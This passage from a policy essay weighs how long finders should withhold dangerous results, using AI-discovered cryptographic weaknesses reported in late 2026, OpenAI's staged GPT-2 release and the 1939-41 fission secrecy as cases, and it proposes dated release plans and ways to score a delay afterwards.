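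Withholding the methods is easy to justify, because a method would let an attacker skip the research and defenders don't need it to switch to another algorithm. The case for withholding the dates is weaker. They might help rivals estimate how strong a model has to be to find the weaknesses, but outsiders need them to work out how long the public went without a warning. The companies could publish a hash of the dates now and the dates themselves later.

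### How much time the silence buys

The companies now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. The American government's deadlines are much later. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to the migration. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the agency would disallow quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035, with earlier milestones for federal bodies in 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. An executive order in June had set the same three years, with 2030 and 2031 applying to the most important systems.

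The table counts from 5 December and assumes that each deadline falls at the end of its period. The last two columns give the chance that nobody else has found the weaknesses by each deadline, if rediscovery takes six months or two years on average.

| Deadline | Months away | Still secret, six-month average | Still secret, two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' own systems, first half of 2027 | 7 | 32% | 75% |
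| Key agreement in important federal systems, 2030 | 49 | Under 0.1% | 13% |
| Signatures in those systems, 2031 | 61 | Under 0.1% | 8% |
| All federal systems, 2035 | 109 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

The average time to rediscovery would have to be nearly six years for the secret to have an even chance of lasting until the end of 2030. It may well last long enough for the companies to protect themselves, but almost certainly not long enough for the government's timetable. NIST seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it was planning faster deadlines five weeks after publishing its October report.

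When two companies independently find the same weakness within a short time, a long average wait between the first and second discovery becomes less plausible. Suppose they found it within three months of each other. If the second company would have needed two years on average after the first, the chance of that was 12%. If it would have needed three months on average, the chance was 63%, about five times as high.

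The companies have not revealed whether they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, there is less evidence about how soon others would find either, but there are probably more to find. The companies are also leading American laboratories with similar unreleased models, so they are not typical of everyone who might look. Criminals who rely on open-weight models will probably take longer. If the companies release models this strong in early 2027, and open models follow two to seven months later, criminals could have the necessary ability between spring and autumn that year. They might still lack the computing power to run the attack, since an attack can be a great advance in mathematics and still need a great deal of computation.

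A foreign intelligence agency may not have to wait. The companies themselves wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expect the hacking abilities that AI companies now restrict to be widely available within the year. The weaknesses were also there all along, so somebody may have found them years ago without AI and kept them secret.

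### Messages that attackers have already recorded

Delay does not repair the encryption on data that an attacker has already recorded. When two computers agree on a key, an eavesdropper can store the messages they exchange and the encrypted data that follows. If the eavesdropper later learns to break that kind of key agreement, they can work out the key and read the stored data. Switching to a new algorithm protects only what people send after the switch. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

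Delaying an attack method protects information only if the information becomes worthless during the delay. A message that must stay secret until 2060 gains nothing if an attacker gets the method in 2028 instead of 2027. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while few people will care who reads their shopping history 75 years from now.

Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later, which is a strong reason to announce early that a problem exists. If an organisation needs *y* years to migrate and its messages must stay secret for *x* years after it sends them, the last vulnerable message has to stay secret until *x* + *y* years from now. If attackers get the method sooner than that, they can read some messages that still matter. The finder has no control over *x* but can shorten *y* by warning the public. Each month that an organisation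 delays migrating for lack of a warning adds another month of recorded messages that nobody can protect afterwards.

Signatures are less exposed, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the old key. An organisation that replaces its keys in time is safe. The danger is equipment that nobody can update. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, expects unmaintained or effectively frozen systems to be the hardest part of the transition, and quotes another analyst's warning that equipment bought today may still be running in twenty years. An early announcement helps here too, because buyers can insist on equipment that accepts new algorithms.

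### The case against the announcement

A day before the companies' statement, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) published the fullest criticism, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Soghoian objected that the government had told the public about weak encryption without naming it, while the people who could explain kept quiet. Soghoian acknowledges that these experts are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak. Their silence left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information.

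The official warnings also seemed to disagree. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's notice described a "significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) quotes a longer passage, which shows that the NSA was also counting the danger from quantum computers. But a hospital's technical staff should not have to work that out. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reports that security experts were trying to calm people down the next day.

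People who had received private briefings made things worse. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He later told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which allow large RSA keys for now. An operator who believed the first message might have rushed to replace systems that could safely wait.

Soghoian mainly fears that kind of rush. Organisations would be making changes on the scale of the Year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing, and a hurried migration can itself take important systems offline. This is a serious drawback, though the agencies wanted some hurry. If the algorithms had been named, organisations would have known which systems to migrate quickly.

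Bitcoin fell too, by more than 25%, from about $59,600 at the close on 1 December to near $43,200 on the afternoon of 5 December. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies did not say in their statement whether the weaknesses affect these curves. The price jumped by about 3% within minutes of the statement and soon fell back. The statement's vagueness probably caused some of the loss, because holders of every currency had to guess whether it was affected. But if the weaknesses do affect bitcoin, naming them would also have caused a fall, perhaps a larger one.

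### The companies' defence

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models for this ability before release because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They also argue that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attacks. They consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and they are adding safeguards to keep those models from helping people develop new attacks.

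Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed alongside the essay, so she has an interest in people continuing to trust cryptography. Her argument does not depend on that interest.

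Her argument justifies looking for the weaknesses, but it gives much less support to keeping them secret for long, because if adversaries will find them anyway, the secrecy has to be brief. Goldwasser also credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent review, and outsiders cannot review results they have not seen. The lattice results had that review before publication, but for the withheld findings the public has to rely on what the companies and the government say.

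The companies were right to withhold the methods and to support a public warning. The weakest decision was to leave the algorithms unnamed after the NSA published a list that experts could read as a strong hint. If the experts guessed correctly, attackers who employ cryptographers know roughly where to look, while a small company still does not know what to replace first. If they guessed wrongly, secrecy may be misleading rivals, which has some value, but it is also misleading defenders.

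### Writing a release plan

Neither the companies nor the agencies have announced a date for naming the algorithms or publishing the methods. Without a date, each decision to wait longer is easy to defend because some system is always unrepaired. A finder can avoid this by writing a release plan before the delay starts and giving a dated copy to an outside party.

1. **A default date for each piece of information.** The people who can fix the problem hear on the first day. The public announcement, the names of the affected systems and the method can each have a later date, which the finder can take from the stopping rule. For the weaknesses of late 2026, a sensible plan would name the algorithms within weeks. It would require the companies to publish the methods on 30 June 2027, when their own migration should be complete, or to defend an extension in public.

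2. **Triggers that bring the date forward.** One is a sign of rediscovery, such as a rival's paper, an unexplained forged signature or success by a test team that has only public tools. Another is a leak of accurate details. The last is a finished fix, which the plan should define as a share of systems that have installed it, say 90%, so that nobody can argue about it later. Each trigger needs a time limit for the response. Anthropic's seven-day limit for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting is a reasonable model, though it is too short for replacing an algorithm, so the finder should publish a warning and a work-around in that time and the method afterwards. The plan should also include a short holding statement for false rumours, written before there are any. To avoid confirming a true rumour by silence, the finder should use the same wording whether a rumour is true or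 not.

3. **Somebody outside the finder who can challenge an extension.** This person or group needs to see the result, the evidence that defenders are using the time and any sign of rediscovery. It must be free to announce that it disagrees without revealing why, and to keep its access afterwards, or it will have the same reason to stay quiet as the experts Soghoian describes. CIRG has the expertise, and according to Drake its organisers want to turn it into an independent non-profit, but it would need written authority. A government agency should not have this role alone, because it may want to use the weakness itself. Soghoian argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws already favours secrecy, and that it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption at all.

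4. **A cap on extensions.** The plan could allow two extensions of three weeks each. In the earlier example with uncertain rediscovery, a finder that planned to publish after two and a half months would then have to publish within four. That would lose about a fifth of the average gain, far less than waiting six months would. If the fix is still unfinished when the last extension runs out, the finder publishes anyway, starting with whatever helps defenders most and leaving out any working code until they have had time to act on it.

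## Checking afterwards whether the delay paid

Once a finder has published everything, it can look back and ask whether the silence did any good. There are three tests:

1. Did others get the result later than they would have if the finder had published at once?
2. Did anyone use the extra time for something that would otherwise have come too late?
3. Was there less harm than there would have been without the delay?

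Rivals' dated records can often show when they got the result, and a list of finished repairs shows what defenders did in the meantime. It is much harder to tell whether the delay reduced harm, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the delay.

### Why a quiet year proves little

A lack of attacks after a delay, like the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release, could mean that the delay worked or that the result was always harmless.

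Suppose a result has a 50% chance of being harmless, a 25% chance of being dangerous with the delay preventing the harm, and a 25% chance of being dangerous with the delay failing. A year without incident has a 95% chance of happening if the result is harmless or the delay works, and a 20% chance if the delay fails. After such a year, the three chances become 62%, 31% and 7%. The finder can nearly rule out a failed delay, but a harmless result is still twice as likely as a successful delay, as it was at the start.

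A judge can learn more by looking at what happens after publication to systems that never got the fix. If attackers hit those systems but not the protected ones, the result was dangerous and the defence probably worked. If nobody attacks the unprotected systems either, the danger was probably small. Organisations that install fixes quickly also tend to be better defended in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect.

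### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only its smallest version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), it hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

| Date (2019) | Release | Size |
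|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's small model | 124 million |
| May | OpenAI's medium model, with sample outputs and a basic detector | 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI's large model | 774 million |
| Late August | OpenGPT-2, an independent copy of the full model | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI's full model | 1.5 billion |

The final date is from Synced (2019). OpenAI therefore withheld the full weights for nearly nine months, but the added delay was about six, because anyone could download a close equivalent in August. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained it without prior experience of language models. They adapted the public code of Grover, the fake-news model, and their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of their tests. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud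 computing, which Google provided.

The delay was shorter for anyone able to train such a model. By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its update on the model. Others may have done so without telling anyone.

Anyone assessing a delay should check that a claimed copy works before counting it as a rediscovery. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to release his model in defiance of OpenAI. Leahy later decided against release, and admitted in *Addendum* that the model was not identical to GPT-2 and that mistakes had spoiled the evaluation.

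OpenAI and its partners used the delay for research. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at two more universities worked on bias and on detecting the model's text.

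The work on detection did not produce an adequate defence. In August, OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Its post on the final release of *GPT-2* reports a detection rate of about 95%, which the company considered too low for a detector working alone. If a website got a million posts a day, 1% of them synthetic, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 real ones, so about five of every six flags would be mistakes. At 99.9%, about one in eleven would be.

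OpenAI decided to release the full model partly because it was only slightly more convincing than the large one. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the large model and 6.07 for the medium one. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat and that a determined attacker could build a copy. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

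The full GPT-2 was probably close to harmless, so the delay probably prevented very little. The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence for this, but the absence of a disaster afterwards is better evidence, because anyone could then use the full model and no adequate detector existed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a cofounder of Anthropic, reviewed the decision five years on in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems.

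### Was the practice worth having?

Critics had said much of this at the time. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's plan relied on the model being hard to copy, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan compared the delay of several months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. Others thought the warnings were marketing. Oren Etzioni, whose institute helped build Grover, praised the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

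Clark now suspects that the slow release led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Those copies did not give attackers the model sooner than an immediate release would have, but they may have taught more groups how to train the next one. The price of training also fell quickly. Clark estimated that a model that cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 cost $250 by 2024, and Willison (2024) put the later figure at about $20 in *GPT-2 five years later*. This drop weakens the case for permanent denial much more than the case for a delay of months.

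OpenAI's defenders say the benefit of the delay was the practice itself. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating one. OpenAI had called the release an experiment in responsible disclosure from the start, so this was not just an excuse invented when the danger failed to appear. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover explicitly adopted similar staged releases within months. OpenAI also wrote a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share unreleased models.

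Other developers did learn from GPT-2, as the defenders say, but practice has to improve later decisions to be worth much. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Earlier practice with staged release had not made the weights secure. A false alarm also makes the next warning less believable, so the value of practice depends partly on what the finder claims about the danger. OpenAI could have run the same experiment while making weaker claims about the danger of GPT-2.

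### Physicists and fission, 1939

The stakes were much higher when physicists tried to keep nuclear fission research secret, and historians have had decades to study whether the secrecy helped. In January 1939, news spread that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

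Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to withhold work on them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that the French team heard nothing more for weeks, assumed the idea had been dropped, and published evidence in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the same thing and asked their journal to delay printing it.

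Szilard's friends then proposed a broader agreement. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused in early April.

The French team had several reasons for publishing. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the team thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement or that the papers would stay out of Germany, and losing credit could have cost them research funding. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the team's main result.

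The French team thought physicists everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries. Szilard's first attempt to withhold results therefore delayed the Columbia papers by a few weeks and probably did not delay Germany at all.

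### The papers held back from 1940

Publication continued freely for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account. But some American physicists began to withhold individual papers. In February 1940 Szilard held back calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor could work. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper on how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium.

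In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process that Turner had described, without seeing the connection. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled publication across the country. APS News (2024) describes a list of 18 papers that the *Physical Review* held back, including reports on plutonium that reached the journal in early 1941 and came out in 1946.

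Those five years do not measure the added delay. In July 1940, less than two months after Turner agreed to wait, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed in a secret German report that a reactor could make a new element suitable for a bomb. Withholding Turner's idea therefore gained little time over Germany, though withholding the American measurements of plutonium may have gained much more.

### The graphite measurement

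Historians disagree most about a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used as a moderator. Fermi was furious at the suggestion that he keep this secret, but he withheld the figure when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to.

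In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and decided it was unsuitable. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart concludes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the German decision was reasonable. Physicists on both sides measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite, then calculated its absorption from

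*σ_a* = 1/(3*N*²*σ_s* *L*²).

Here *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, *L* is the distance measured, and *σ_s* and *σ_a* measure how readily an atom scatters and absorbs neutrons, respectively. Both sides used too low a value for scattering, so both overestimated absorption by roughly 20%.

After correction for this error, the German graphite's absorption was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The difference came mainly from boron. American manufacturers could make graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe burned the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, but boron escapes during burning, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s.

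Park and colleagues weaken the case that secrecy was decisive but do not eliminate it. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron some months later. With that and a slightly better value for scattering, Bothe could have calculated an absorption for carbon of 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the 4.9 the Americans used. The Germans therefore had most of the information they needed, and the American figure might have led them to combine it. But they would still have needed purer coke, so secrecy probably denied them an option they would have struggled to use anyway.

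A study by Katja Grace, presented in *New report* (2015) from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone, but may have made little actual difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives more weight to the institutions that Szilard's campaign created. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he tells Grace that the early self-censorship failed but led to the first serious security review of physics papers, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

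### What Flerov noticed

The silence also led Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, to conclude that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. In 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

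Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because American physicists had not responded to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, as saying that this lack of response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets.

Soviet spies would probably have revealed the American project without Flerov, so the silence may have advanced the Soviet programme only slightly. Anyone estimating the time gained should still subtract this effect. A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on an active subject gives rivals the same kind of clue, especially if its best-known researchers on the subject also stop speaking about it.

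### Did fission secrecy pay?

The secrecy of 1939 did not delay anyone for long. Secrecy from 1940 onwards probably delayed some German work, though nobody can say by how much. American physicists kept working during that time, but their government made little use of the time. Its uranium committee was nearly inactive in spring 1940, and according to Wellerstein a true bomb programme began only in late 1942, after British scientists had persuaded American officials that a bomb was practical.

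Whether the secrecy reduced harm depends partly on which harms one counts. Szilard wanted to prevent a German bomb, and Germany never built one. But the delay also protected an American project that produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Someone who counts the deaths there may judge the secrecy very differently from someone who counts only the German threat.

The secrecy also lasted far longer than its founders intended. Wellerstein notes that even military planners expected most of it to end shortly after the war. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, but much of the secrecy became permanent.

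Ord (2022) warns against expecting events to repeat the history of the atomic bomb, because chance played a large part in it. Chance also affects how a decision to withhold turns out, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was good. Judging the decision also requires knowing what the finder expected when making it.

### What to write down at the start

A finder that writes a release plan should include its expectations in the plan before the delay starts. The table shows an invented record that OpenAI could have written in February 2019, along with what a judge would have found that November.

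| Entry | What OpenAI could have written | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rediscovery | 50% chance that an equivalent model is public by November | One was public in late August |
| Planned use of the time | Build a detector that is right 99.9% of the time | About 95% |
| Expected cost | Other groups spend $100,000 on copies | Five copies at OpenGPT-2's price would have cost $250,000 |
| Failure | An equivalent model is public before the detector works | This happened in August |

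With this definition of failure, OpenAI would have had to reconsider in August instead of keeping to its schedule until November. It might still have continued for practice, but it would have had to say so and state what it hoped to learn.

The rediscovery forecast should give probabilities for several dates, because a single date is nearly always wrong. A judge can then score each probability *p* with the Brier score,

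(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a finder gives a 30% chance of rediscovery within three months and 60% within six, and a rival gets the result in the fifth month. The scores are 0.09 and 0.16, while a finder that said 50% for both dates would get 0.25 each time. A laboratory needs many such forecasts before the average reveals much about its judgement.

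The judge should ask rivals when they found the result, since they have less reason to hide this after publication. Historians could reconstruct what German physicists knew about graphite only because the reports survived. Until the rivals answer, the judge should mark the forecast unresolved rather than count their silence as a success.

The record needs a target and a starting measurement for each planned use of the time, like the measurement the DNA-screening researchers took before the patches. It should also list which defenders received protection and when, so that whoever judges the delay can later compare them with defenders who did not.

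Expected costs should include a monthly estimate of lost work. The finder should also record its evidence for each harm it fears. Clark regrets that OpenAI predicted several misuses of GPT-2 without doing enough experiments to support the predictions. Without that evidence, a judge who later sees no harm cannot tell whether the fear was reasonable.

The finder should not score its own record, because it will be tempted to count every quiet month as a success. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. That board could also keep the record and publish the scores. It is too early to score the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding, but the companies could give a board their forecasts now, before anyone knows how long the secret will last.
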